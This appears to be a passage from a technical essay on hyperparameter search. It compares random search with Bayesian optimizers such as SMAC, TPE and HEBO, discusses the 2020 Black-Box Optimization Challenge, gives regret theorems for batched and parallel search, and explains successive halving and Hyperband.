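In the 117-dataset comparison, random search got twice the machine time, and any time SMAC and TPE spent fitting surrogates and choosing trials counted against their hour. In the neural network experiment, the budget counted only training steps, not the time spent choosing trials.

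Random search needs between one and two times the budget of SMAC or TPE to match their average rank after an hour. This range may not hold for every dataset, since random search could need ten times a method's budget to match it on a few datasets and still, with only double the budget, have the better average rank. The ratio could also differ in longer searches, because the surrogate would have more results to learn from.

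The comparison covers two programs with their default settings, both of which use only adaptive selection, so it doesn't establish a limit on what adaptation in general can achieve.

The ratio matters for parallel work because random trials can all run at once, while Bayesian methods, as Li and colleagues note, are iterative by design and so don't fit naturally into parallel computing. If a Bayesian search completes 200 trials on a dataset in its hour, one after another, a laboratory with 400 machines could run 400 random trials in a single round of at most six minutes, the limit on each configuration. The random search would use about twice the compute and finish in a tenth of the time, with a result that ranks at least as well on average.

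## The 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge

Random search with double the budget outranked SMAC and TPE on the 117 datasets. But in the Black-Box Optimization Challenge, described by Turner and colleagues, random search needed 121 times as many trials to match the winner. The contest ran from July to October 2020 as part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A black-box optimizer uses only the model configurations it has tried and their scores.

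Few researchers used such optimizers at the time. Turner and colleagues cite Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey of authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, which found that most of those who tuned hyperparameters did so by hand or with grid or random search.

### How the contest worked

Sixty-five teams each submitted a program, which the organizers ran without human help on 60 tuning problems the teams had never seen. The problems used standard machine-learning models and real datasets. Teams that knew the problems in advance could have built good configurations into their programs, so hiding the problems made the contest a fairer test of search.

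Losses on different problems come in different units, so the organizers rescaled them before averaging. If L₁ is the loss to expect from one random guess, L* is the best known loss, and L is the loss of the program's best trial, then

score = 100 × (L₁ − L) / (L₁ − L*).

For example, if random guesses average 30% error and the best known configuration has 10% error, a program that reaches 12% scores 90.

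The organizers ran every program repeatedly and used a bootstrap to check the ranking. This method draws many new samples from the finished runs, with some runs appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and recalculates the ranking for each sample. If two teams often swap places, the difference between their scores may be due only to luck.

### How many random trials each score was worth

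HEBO, a program from Huawei, won the challenge. The other three rows in the table are baselines that the organizers ran. TuRBO is a Gaussian-process method that concentrates on small regions around good configurations, and Hyperopt is a software package that uses TPE.

| Optimizer, with 128 trials | Mean score | Gap to the best known result | Random trials needed to match | Multiple of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
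| HEBO (winner) | 93.5 | 6.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 11.1 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 17.6 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 24.2 | 128 | 1 |

If every trial took an hour, a laboratory with 15,512 machines could match in one hour what the winner would achieve in 16 hours with 8 machines, but it would use 121 times the compute. Matching TPE in an hour would take only 477 machines.

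The multiple rises steeply because random search improves more and more slowly as it approaches the optimum. Raising the score from 75.8 to 82.4 takes 349 more random trials, or about 53 per point. Each point takes about 350 trials between 82.4 and 88.9, and about 2,800 between 88.9 and 93.5. HEBO's gap to the optimum was a little over a quarter of random search's, and random search took 121 times as many trials to match it.

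Small changes in a high score therefore have a large effect on the multiple. If the winner had scored 92.5 instead of 93.5, interpolation between the table's rows suggests it would have matched a random search with about 75 times as many trials. Another reason the figure of 121 is the least certain in the table is that the organizers had 32,768 random trials per problem, enough for only two separate searches of 15,512, though averaging over 60 problems reduces the effect of luck.

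### Mean and median scores

The median scores were much higher than the means. Random search had a median of 88.7 and a mean of 75.8, while the winner had a median of 99.2 and a mean of 93.5.

Occasional failures can produce this difference. If 19 runs score 99 and one scores 0, the median is 99 but the mean is about 94. The winner's mean could come from a program that nearly reaches the best known result in most runs but gets only halfway there in about one run in nine.

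By the median, random search already did quite well, and the winner led it by 10.5 points instead of 17.7. But the winner's median gap was only 0.8 points, about a fourteenth of random search's 11.3. The multiple of 121 applies to the mean and could be quite different for the median.

A laboratory with spare machines could avoid some of these failures without extra rounds. If a search fails by bad luck one time in nine, two independent copies running side by side both fail only one time in 81. A second copy would not help if the failures came from a few problems that the program always handles badly.

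### Why HEBO did better than older methods

In *HEBO*, Cowen-Rivers, Lyu and colleagues (2020) describe the winning program as ordinary Bayesian optimization with a set of fixes. They studied 108 public tuning problems made with Bayesmark, a benchmarking package. The problems combine nine types of model with six small datasets, and each has two to nine hyperparameters.

An ordinary Gaussian process assumes scores are equally noisy for every configuration. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested this by running 50 configurations ten times each on every problem. Noise differed significantly between configurations on about two thirds of the problems. HEBO deals with this by output warping, which transforms the scores nonlinearly so they fit the model's assumptions better.

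The standard model also assumes that scores change equally fast across the whole search space, but a small change in the learning rate might matter a great deal in one part of its range and hardly at all in another. HEBO therefore stretches some parts of each hyperparameter's range and compresses others, by amounts it learns from the trials. This input warping significantly improved the model's fit on 79 of the 108 problems and significantly worsened it on none. Output warping significantly improved the fit on 58 problems and significantly worsened it on 25.

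HEBO also combines three acquisition functions, because different functions often lead to different configurations. The three are expected improvement, the probability of any improvement, and the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty. HEBO searches for configurations that no other configuration beats on all three. There are usually many of these, so it can fill a round of eight with varied configurations.

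Cowen-Rivers and colleagues then removed or added one component at a time. Output warping mattered most, followed by the combination of acquisition functions and then input warping. These fixes address Jamieson's objection about unknown smoothness. HEBO had the best average score on 74 of the 108 problems, though its developers had also used these problems to identify the flaws in ordinary methods.

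### Smaller gains in other benchmarks

Kégl measured a much smaller advantage for HEBO. His 2023 study compared 11 search programs, one trial at a time, on five datasets and five classifiers with two to four hyperparameters each. The best three programs, HEBO, AX from Meta and BlendSearch from Microsoft, were two to three times as fast as random search. Kégl works at the Huawei laboratory that developed HEBO, but he ran every program as its documentation suggested and did not consult the developers.

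Kégl first trained every configuration on a coarse grid so that the programs could look up the results, which made thousands of repeated searches practical. Each grid had N configurations, with N between 63 and 315, and each search had √N, 2√N or 3√N trials, or between 8 and about 54. In the table, 0 is the expected result of random search with the same number of trials, and 100 is the result of trying the whole grid.

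| Program | √N trials | 2√N trials | 3√N trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEBO | 33 | 63 | 74 |
| BlendSearch | 24 | 56 | 64 |
| AX | 56 | 50 | 22 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | −1 | 6 | 29 |
| BayesOpt (a basic Gaussian-process program) | 19 | −21 | −49 |

TPE hardly improved on random search until it had the largest budget, and BayesOpt fell further behind as its budget grew. AX did best with the fewest trials. Kégl suggests this may be because AX spreads out its first trials well, which requires no results from earlier trials.

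Random search without repeats covers the whole grid in N trials, so the largest speedup a program can show with 3√N trials is √N / 3, which is between 2.6 and 5.9 on these grids. With √N trials, the limit is between 8 and 18. This design therefore could not have produced a multiple like 121, and a speedup of two to three times is a large part of what was possible at the highest budget. The study doesn't show how HEBO would compare on a finer grid.

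Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026) got an intermediate result in *tidyHEBO* when they reran the 108 public problems in July 2026. They gave each program 100 trials, one at a time, and scored the results on the contest's scale. HEBO scored 93.3, a standard Gaussian-process method 89.7 and random search 86.7. Their own program, a redesigned HEBO, scored 92.6, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate HEBO's performance.

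Random search scored about 11 points higher on the public problems than in the contest, despite having fewer trials, so these problems were probably easier for it. HEBO halved random search's gap to the best known result. If extra random trials improved a given score by as much as they did in the contest, HEBO's 100 trials would match about 1,000 random ones, and the standard method's 100 would match about 250. These estimates are rough because the two sets of problems differ.

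The choice of optimizer also mattered in *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (February 2026), a benchmark of a method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On regression datasets, where the models predict a number, SMAC had an average rank of 1.4, TPE 2.6, random draws from a grid 3.2, and Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process 3.7 (lower is better). On classification datasets, the Gaussian process did about as well as TPE, and random draws did worse. Ranks can't be converted into numbers of random trials, but SMAC's lead and the Gaussian process's poor result on regression suggest that "Bayesian optimization" is too broad a category to have a single multiple.

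### Why the 2016 and 2020 results differ

TPE took part in both comparisons, which gives some idea of how much the optimizer's quality matters. In 2016, it ranked below random search with twice the budget. In 2020, it matched random search with 3.7 times as many trials, while HEBO, on the same problems and with the same number of trials as TPE, matched random search with 121 times as many. HEBO's multiple was about 32 times TPE's, while TPE's own result probably changed much less between the two comparisons. Better optimizers therefore seem to explain most of the difference between 2016 and 2020, although part of the factor of 32 arises because the multiple rises steeply near the optimum.

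The rounds of eight can't explain why adaptive methods did better in 2020 than in 2016. They should have made the contest harder, because the programs had to choose eight trials at once, whereas SMAC and TPE in 2016 could use every earlier result before choosing each trial. When Zhukov and colleagues let their program choose up to eight trials at a time on 19 simulated science problems, the gap to the best result, added up over the whole search, was 25% larger on the median problem than with single trials.

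The contest's time rules were more favourable to adaptive methods than those of 2016, because time spent choosing trials didn't reduce the number of trials a program could run. In the hour allowed in 2016, a program that needed 20 seconds to choose each trial could have completed at most 180, even if training took no time. Random search completed more than that on over half of the datasets.

The smaller number of hyperparameters may also have helped. The public Bayesmark problems have at most nine, while the 2016 search space had an effective dimension of about 15. But low dimension is not enough by itself. The Bayesian methods also lost on the three-hyperparameter problem that Li and colleagues tested, and Kégl found that several programs gained little or nothing with two to four hyperparameters.

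The contest also differed in using validation scores, while the 2016 comparison used test data, on which the Bayesian methods' lead was smaller. Kégl also used test data, and in one of his experiments the full grid search chose a configuration that did worse on it than the one chosen by a random search over a small part of the grid. Near the optimum, where random search needs thousands of trials to gain a point, some of the difference between validation scores is luck. Random search could therefore need well under 15,512 trials to match HEBO on test data, but nobody measured this in the contest.

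Rescaling the scores also makes the results look further apart than they are. If a random guess has an error of 12% and the best known configuration has an error of 10%, HEBO's lead of 17.7 points over random search is a difference of 0.35 percentage points in error. Nearly all the differences in the 2016 comparison were similarly within half a point. If a random guess instead has an error of 50%, the same lead is worth about 7 percentage points, and a multiple of 121 is compatible with either difference.

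The two results are therefore consistent. A laboratory that is satisfied with TPE's result could replace the adaptive rounds with a few times as many parallel trials. Getting the last few points of the score would take a hundred times as many, so the laboratory should first check that those points make a noticeable difference to the model.

### Starting with knowledge from earlier problems

For the main ranking, the organizers hid the names of the hyperparameters, so a program could not distinguish a learning rate from the number of trees in a forest. When the organizers revealed the names, some teams' scores improved because their programs could use knowledge from earlier problems, which is called a warm start. Li and colleagues had removed a similar feature from Feurer's system in 2016.

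A warm start uses the results of earlier experiments without adding rounds to the new search. Random search can also use past results, so a laboratory could keep the part of an adaptive search's advantage that comes from warm starting even if it ran all its new experiments in a single round.

### Batch sizes and early stopping

The contest never ran the same optimizer with different batch sizes. The multiple of 121 applies to 16 rounds of 8, and the results don't show how much of it would remain with four rounds of 32. HEBO scored 93.5 in the contest and 93.3 when Zhukov and colleagues ran it one trial at a time. These scores don't establish that rounds of eight work as well as single trials, because the problems were different and HEBO had 128 trials in the contest but 100 in the other test. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested HEBO both in 16 rounds of 8 and in 100 single trials on the same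 public problems, but the total number of trials again changed along with the batch size.

The random trials were also independent draws, so a space-filling design might have matched each program with somewhat fewer trials.

The contest also excluded early stopping, so the results measure only adaptive selection. BOHB combines early stopping with a method similar to TPE, and Cowen-Rivers and colleagues had to switch off the early stopping before they could compare BOHB with the others. But early stopping doesn't always help. On the regression datasets in the tree-boosting benchmark, Hyperband had an average rank of 5.8, well behind random draws that trained every model in full, which averaged 3.2.

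## How many rounds adaptive search needs

Suppose a model trains normally at low learning rates and fails above some threshold, and a laboratory wants to locate that threshold among N closely spaced values. Each trial shows whether the threshold lies above or below the value tested. If the laboratory runs k evenly spaced trials in a round, they divide the remaining values into k + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the threshold. The search can finish in r rounds if

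(k + 1)^r ≥ N.

For a million values, the smallest possible k is as follows.

| Rounds | Trials per round | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Going from one round to two saves 998,001 trials, but going from 19 rounds to 20 saves only one. Twenty rounds need 20 trials, and 19 rounds need 21 if two of the rounds run two trials each. A laboratory with 99 machines could finish in three rounds instead of 20, using about 15 times the compute.

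These savings depend on how much each result reveals. In the threshold problem, one trial can rule out half of the remaining values. If the laboratory were looking for a single good value, and testing nearby values did not help locate it, each trial would rule out only the value tested. The search could then take 999,999 trials however many rounds it used, and extra rounds would help only by letting the laboratory stop early. In a treasure hunt, each clue gives the location of the next, so a hunt with 20 clues takes 20 rounds unless there are enough searchers to look everywhere at once.

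The 2020 contest ran every program in 16 rounds, so it can't show which of these problems hyperparameter search resembles.

### Choosing a round of trials without results

Franceschi and colleagues call model-based search inherently sequential, because its surrogate model learns only from finished trials. If a program filled a round of eight by applying a rule such as expected improvement eight times, it would pick the same configuration every time. Picking the eight highest-ranked configurations would be little better, because they would usually be close neighbours. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012) tried both shortcuts with a similar rule in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, and both did poorly.

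One solution is to give each chosen configuration a placeholder score, then refit the surrogate before choosing the next. In the "constant liar" method of Ginsbourger and colleagues, every pending trial gets the same score, such as the best or worst so far. A bad score pushes the remaining choices away from the pending trials, while a good one lets them stay close. The Kriging Believer, which *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) also describes, uses the surrogate's prediction as the placeholder. The program can instead calculate the expected improvement of a whole round, but then it must choose all the settings jointly, which means searching 72 dimensions for eight trials with nine hyperparameters.

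Desautels and colleagues avoided made-up scores with a method called GP-BUCB, which keeps the predicted scores fixed during a round and updates only the uncertainty. This is possible because the formula for a Gaussian process's variance depends on the locations of the trials but not their scores, so the program can calculate how much a pending trial will reduce the uncertainty before the trial finishes.

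In an example with invented numbers, higher scores are better and the program ranks configurations by predicted score plus twice its standard deviation. Configurations A and B are neighbours whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, and C is far from both.

| Configuration | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Rank value at first | Rank value once A is pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | – |
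| B | 0.45 | 1 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

B initially looks almost as promising as A, but the pending trial of A will provide most of the information that a trial of B would. The program therefore tries C on its second machine.

Local penalization, which González and colleagues introduced in 2015, lowers the acquisition value around each pending trial. It sets the width of the penalized area using an estimate of how fast the score can change. For example, if the best possible accuracy is about 95% and accuracy changes by at most 10 points per unit of distance, the best configuration is probably at least 0.3 units away from a pending trial with a predicted accuracy of 92%.

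Thompson sampling uses randomness to spread out the trials. For each machine, the program draws a random function from those that are plausible under the surrogate, then tests the configuration that is best under that function. When many functions are plausible, the machines usually test different configurations. In *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) found that adding placeholder results to this method made it perform about the same or slightly worse on many problems.

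### Experiments with different batch sizes

In a longer 2014 version of their paper, Desautels, Krause and Burdick compared running trials one at a time with running them in batches, keeping the total number of trials fixed. In one problem, which used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, the search had to find which of 116 electrode pairs produced the strongest leg-muscle response. The table shows what each method chose on its 200th trial, over 200 repeats. GP-UCB is the one-at-a-time version of GP-BUCB, and the two SM methods are older ways of choosing a batch.

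| Method | Batch size | Chose the best pair | Chose one of the best two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB | 1 | 20% | 63.5% |
| GP-BUCB | 5 | 35% | 84% |
| SM-UCB | 5 | 30.5% | 91% |
| SM-MEI | 5 | 36% | 96.5% |

The batch methods did better despite having less information at each choice. Desautels and colleagues suggest that they had set every method to explore too little. With that setting, GP-UCB could settle early on a mediocre pair, whereas choosing in batches forced more exploration at the start. A better-tuned sequential search might have removed the difference, so the result doesn't show that batches are better in general.

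They also compared batches of 5, 10 and 20 trials. Larger batches did worse at first, because the search had to choose more trials before seeing any results, but they generally remained competitive with single trials. On a vaccine-design problem with 3,089 candidates, larger batches were less likely to miss the best candidates entirely.

Kandasamy and colleagues compared parallel search methods for choosing the layer sizes of a six-layer image classifier. Each method had four GPUs for two hours, and training one network took about 4 to 16 minutes. Thompson sampling in synchronized rounds of four completed 56–68 trials and reached 77.2% test accuracy. The asynchronous version completed 80–88 trials and reached about 80%. Asynchronous random search completed 93–105 trials and reached 76.1%, with an uncertainty of nearly two points. Waiting for the slowest network in each round therefore removed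 most of the benefit of adaptive selection.

If training times were spread evenly between 4 and 16 minutes, a network would take 10 minutes on average, but the slowest of four would average 13.6. Synchronized rounds have to wait for the slowest network, so they would complete 74% as many trials as asynchronous search, about the ratio in the experiment. The loss grows with the number of machines and the spread of training times. With 100 machines and exponentially distributed times, synchronized rounds would complete about a fifth as many trials as asynchronous search.

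The methods ranked differently when Kandasamy and colleagues counted trials instead of hours. On a synthetic test function, running one trial at a time did best, and synchronized rounds did slightly better than asynchronous search because a synchronized search has more finished results each time it chooses new trials. The more recent test by Zhukov and colleagues also suggests that running trials in batches makes each trial moderately less effective.

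### Theorems on many rounds of fixed size

Several theorems support the idea that moderate batches lose little. They are stated in terms of regret, the gap between a trial's score and the best possible score. Simple regret is the gap for the best configuration found, and cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all trials.

Kandasamy and colleagues proved a bound on simple regret for Thompson sampling. They assume that the score function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the program knows. After n trials in sequence, the expected simple regret is at most on the order of

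√(Ψₙ log(n) / n),

where Ψₙ is the most information that n trials could provide about the function. With M machines, the bound is larger by a factor that depends on how much the pending trials could reveal about the function. An initial phase of trials spread out to reduce the uncertainty everywhere keeps this factor below a constant. The phase needs at most on the order of M trials multiplied by a power of log M, which can be many times M. After it, n trials on M machines are almost as good as n trials in sequence, up to that constant, and finish in about 1/M of the time.

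The constant can be enormous. Desautels and colleagues proved a similar result for GP-BUCB in 2012, with a multiplier on the regret that doesn't depend on the batch size. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth scores, the multiplier is exp((2d/e)^d), where d is the number of hyperparameters. That is about 9 for two hyperparameters and more than 10³² for four. The multiplier is only an upper limit, and their experiments showed no increase in regret near that size, but a guarantee this loose is useless for choosing a batch size.

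Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved a better bound on cumulative regret for a version of Thompson sampling. They assume that the function has limited complexity, not that it was drawn at random. The number of pending trials adds to their bound, whereas it multiplied earlier bounds that had no initial phase. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound for 10,000 trials with 100 pending is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, and the new one is 100 + √10,000 = 200, compared with 100 for running one trial at a time. They also question a step in the proof of an earlier bound without the multiplier, from *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013).

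These results all apply only when there are many more trials than machines. A laboratory that splits 12,800 trials among 128 machines still has about 100 rounds to learn from. One that runs 128 trials on 128 machines has only one round, and these theorems don't imply that it will do as well as a sequential search.

### Theorems on very few rounds

Other theorems limit the number of rounds directly. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a searcher repeatedly chooses among fixed options with noisy rewards, much like retraining a few fixed configurations with different random seeds. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studied two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extended the analysis to any number. With T trials, about log log T rounds are enough to bring the worst-case cumulative regret within logarithmic factors of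 the best possible. Achieving the much lower regret possible when the options differ by known minimum gaps takes about log T rounds. For a million trials, log log T is about 4 and log T is about 20, using base-2 logarithms.

Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, proved a similar result for Gaussian-process search over a large space, also assuming a limit on the function's complexity. In each round, their method tests the configurations with the highest uncertainty, which it can choose without waiting for that round's results. It then discards every configuration whose most optimistic estimate is below another's most pessimistic estimate, and the next round covers only those that remain.

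The rounds have to grow. Each round's size is the square root of the product of T, the total number of trials, and the previous round's size. For 1,000 trials, this gives rounds of 32, 179 and 424, with the remaining 365 in the last round. A million trials would take five rounds. Keeping the early rounds small limits how many trials are run before there are any results to guide the search. Desautels and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a method that ends a round once its trials could have revealed a set amount of information. It mostly ran single trials at first and soon switched to the largest batches allowed.

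Li and Scarlett also worked out the regret for a fixed number of rounds. The table uses the squared exponential kernel and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Order of cumulative regret | Value for 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 100 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 52 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 40 |
| 6 | T^(32/63) | 33 |
| Unlimited | T^(1/2) | 32 |

As in the threshold problem, the second round makes by far the largest difference. Li and Scarlett proved that no method with round sizes fixed in advance can do better by more than logarithmic factors. They also ran 1,000 trials on two artificial functions of two variables. Searches with three, four and six rounds often had similar regret, though fewer rounds tended to be worse. An ordinary sequential search had the lowest regret. Searches with rounds of equal size did much worse than those with rounds that grew.

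The logarithms matter a great deal with more hyperparameters, because the full bound for this kernel includes the factor (log T)^(d/2). With 1,000 trials and four hyperparameters, the bound already exceeds the regret of a search that learns nothing, if every gap is at most 1 and other constants are ignored. Later rounds also help less when the function is rougher. With nine hyperparameters and the common Matérn 5/2 kernel, the same calculation gives regret bounds of about 350 for two rounds and 290 for unlimited rounds.

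Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues proved one of the strongest results on search with few rounds in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (2017). They studied how many tosses it takes to find the most biased of n coins when the biases are unknown but the gap between the best coin and the next is known. A one-round search must toss every coin often enough to rule out a lucky streak among all n. This takes about log n times as many tosses as an adaptive search, which can discard weak coins early and toss only the rest again. The adaptive search needs about log* n rounds to reach the lowest possible order of tosses, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less, which is five for a million coins.

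The coin result is about choosing the best option from a fixed list when scores are noisy. Hyperparameter search also has to find good configurations to put on the list.

### When one round is nearly as good as many

Cumulative regret is a natural measure when every poor choice does harm, as in a medical trial. A bad configuration in a hyperparameter search uses no more compute than a good one of the same size, so simple regret is the better measure there. In the worst case, adaptive selection reduces simple regret surprisingly little.

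If every trial in a search returns the same mediocre score, the scores don't show where to look next, so the program tests a list that someone could have written in advance. A narrow region of good configurations could still lie in the largest gap between the trials. A laboratory could run the same list in a single round and have the same worst-case guarantee.

Novak's survey *On the Power of Adaption* (1996) gives general conditions for this argument. The set of possible functions must be symmetric, meaning it contains the negative of each function in it, and convex, meaning it contains any average of two functions in it. If both conditions hold and evaluations have no noise, adaptive selection reduces the worst-case error in finding a function's best value by at most a small constant factor.

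For functions of limited complexity under a kernel with smoothness ν, Bull (2011), in *Convergence Rates of Efficient Global Optimization Algorithms*, found that the worst-case error after n noise-free trials of d hyperparameters can shrink no faster than n^(−ν/d). A fixed, evenly spread design achieves this rate. With ten hyperparameters and ν = 2.5, halving the error takes 16 times as many trials, with or without adaptation. Cauwet and colleagues cite a similar 1971 result by Sukharev that no design can make the distance from the best configuration to the nearest trial shrink faster than n^(−1/d).

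Noise doesn't change the conclusion much. In Li and Scarlett's proof, N trials at the most uncertain points reduce the uncertainty everywhere to about √(γ/N), where γ is the most information N trials could provide. A program can choose all those points before any trial runs and, once the trials finish, select the configuration with the best predicted score. For the squared exponential kernel, this single round achieves simple regret that is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

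Methods based on this kind of sampling have near-optimal guarantees, but Takeno and Iwazaki describe them as often ineffective in practice. The guarantees have to cover functions with a narrow good region anywhere in the space. On an ordinary tuning problem, the first few dozen trials may show that most of the space is poor, and a program that keeps exploring it evenly wastes most of its trials. The worst-case theorems therefore don't contradict the large advantage of adaptive search in the 2020 contest.

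### When extra machines can't replace rounds

Some problems resemble the treasure hunt. The best-studied example is minimizing a convex function, which has no false minima but may have sharp kinks. At each point it tests, the searcher learns the function's value and its slope in every direction.

Nemirovski proved in 1994 that for functions of d variables on a box-shaped domain, running any fixed power of d tests in parallel each round, such as d² or d¹⁰, can't beat one test per round until the search has run for about d^(1/3) rounds. Balkanski and Singer proved a similar limit for a ball-shaped domain in *Parallelization Does Not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018). Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues raised the limit to about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019). Beyond that point, parallel tests can reduce the number of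 rounds.

The proofs use functions built from a sequence of hidden directions. Searchers can learn almost nothing about the later directions until they find the first, and each round of tests typically reveals only the next part of the sequence. Guessing ahead doesn't help, because a random guess in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given hidden direction. Testing every point on a fine enough grid at once could replace the successive rounds, but a grid with ten values for each of 100 variables would take 10¹⁰⁰ tests.

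This limit has little direct bearing on hyperparameter search, where d is small. With nine hyperparameters, √d is three, and the omitted factors make that number too uncertain to use. But the training inside each trial adjusts millions or billions of parameters by following slopes, and with a billion parameters √d is about 32,000. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural network training, which is not a convex problem, but it does show why extra machines might replace many rounds of hyperparameter trials and still fail to shorten a long chain of training steps.

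### Where hyperparameter search falls

Tuning problems seem to lie between the threshold problem and the search for an isolated good value. Where each one lies depends on how much one trial reveals about untested configurations.

Suppose the target is the best 0.1% of a search space. Random search needs 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of finding it. Now suppose each round's results let the searcher narrow the search to a smaller region that still contains the target, and draw the next trials only from there. In two rounds, the searcher would first find the best 3.2% of the space, then the best 3.2% of that region. The table divides the task equally among the rounds and keeps the overall chance of success at 95%.

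| Rounds | Random trials per round | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 115 | 230 |
| 3 | 39 | 117 |
| 4 | 23 | 92 |
| 6 | 13 | 78 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 |

Under this assumption, the second round saves more than 90% of the trials, and rounds after about the sixth add no benefit. Real searches do less well because a few results are seldom enough to identify the right region with certainty.

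The assumption is most plausible for a few numerical hyperparameters that affect the score smoothly. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, according to Lourie and colleagues. A quadratic function of d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, or 55 for nine hyperparameters. If the loss were exactly quadratic and free of noise, one round of 55 well-chosen trials would be enough to locate the minimum, and a second round could check it. Most of the rounds would go into finding the region where the loss is close to quadratic.

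The 2016 comparison on 117 datasets looks more like the search for an isolated value. SMAC and TPE chose one trial at a time, yet they improved on random search by less than doubling its budget would have. This is perhaps because a score for one classifier is little help in choosing the settings of another. On such a problem the number of adaptive rounds hardly matters, since even unlimited rounds save few trials.

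HEBO's result in the contest is closer to the threshold problem, because its 128 trials in 16 rounds matched 15,512 random trials. The theorems and the idealized table suggest that a well-designed search could keep much of that advantage with four to six rounds. This is a guess about practice, because none of these experiments ran a strong optimizer on real tuning problems with the same number of trials split into two, four, eight and sixteen rounds.

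## Successive halving and its asynchronous version, ASHA

Six rounds of complete trials take at least as long as six training runs. Successive halving can make all its choices in about the time of one run, because it compares partly trained models. In the standard example from the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues start with 81 random configurations and train each for one unit, such as one pass through the training data. They keep the best third, train those to three units, and repeat, tripling the total training each time, until one configuration has had 81 units.

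| Configurations | Training each has had | Units if every stage restarts | Units if training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 configurations in full would take 6,561 units. With 405 units, random search could fully train only five configurations. Five random trials have a 23% chance of including one of the best 5% of configurations, and 81 have a 98% chance. Successive halving benefits from the larger sample only if a good configuration survives every cut.

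A laboratory with 81 machines could fully train all 81 configurations in the time of one run. Successive halving would take just as long but would leave the machines idle about 95% of the time, so the laboratory could use them for other work. With only five machines, fully training all 81 configurations would take 17 times as long as one run, while successive halving would take about 1.4 times as long as one run if it resumed earlier training.

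### How much training a comparison needs

Two configurations are hard to tell apart early if their final losses are close, or if their losses take a long time to settle. Jamieson and Talwalkar made this precise in the original paper that their 2026 award honoured. Let νᵢ be the loss that configuration i eventually reaches, with configuration 1 the best. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any configuration's loss can still be from its final value after t units of training. Configuration i is certain to look worse than the best one when γ(t) is less than half the gap between their final losses, which takes about

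tᵢ = γ⁻¹((νᵢ − ν₁) / 2)

units of training. If γ(t) is 1/t, ruling out a configuration that ends up 0.2 worse than the best takes 10 units, and ruling out one that ends up 0.02 worse takes 100.

Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best of n configurations if its budget exceeds, up to a constant, log₂ n times the sum

t₂ + t₃ + … + tₙ.

Training every configuration equally can require n times the largest tᵢ, because all of them must train for as long as it takes to distinguish the best configuration from the one closest to it. The sum of the tᵢ is much smaller than this when most configurations are clearly bad.

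In one of the paper's examples, the final losses are evenly spaced and γ(t) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Leaving out factors common to both methods, successive halving needs a budget of about 4n log₂ n for n configurations, while training all of them equally needs n² in the worst case. For 1,000 configurations, that is about 40,000 against 1,000,000. The two budgets are equal at 16 configurations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any savings for very small searches.

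Successive halving doesn't require knowing γ, which people rarely know. But without knowing γ, no method can confirm that the winner is the best configuration. For a budget that is too small, Jamieson and Talwalkar could prove only that successive halving's guarantee is weaker than that of equal training only by logarithmic factors.

In their experiments with 100 settings of a kernel classifier, successive halving reached the same error more than ten times as fast as training every setting equally. With 64 settings of a model that predicts film ratings, it was two to eight times as fast.

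### When early results mislead

In his web post on Hyperband, Jamieson says the intuition behind successive halving is that the eventual best configuration is more likely than not to be in the top half early on. He gives the learning rate as an obvious exception. A low learning rate changes the model only slightly at each step, so its loss often starts high and ends low. The following losses are invented.

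| Units of training | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 27 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 81 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The lower learning rate is behind at each of the first three cuts. If enough other configurations also learn quickly, the search drops the lower learning rate before it can overtake them.

Cutting later would avoid this mistake, but the same budget would then cover fewer configurations. Hyperband handles this tradeoff by doing several runs of successive halving, called brackets, each with a different starting point.

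| Configurations at the start | Units before the first cut | Number of cuts | Total units, restarting each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 4 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 324 |
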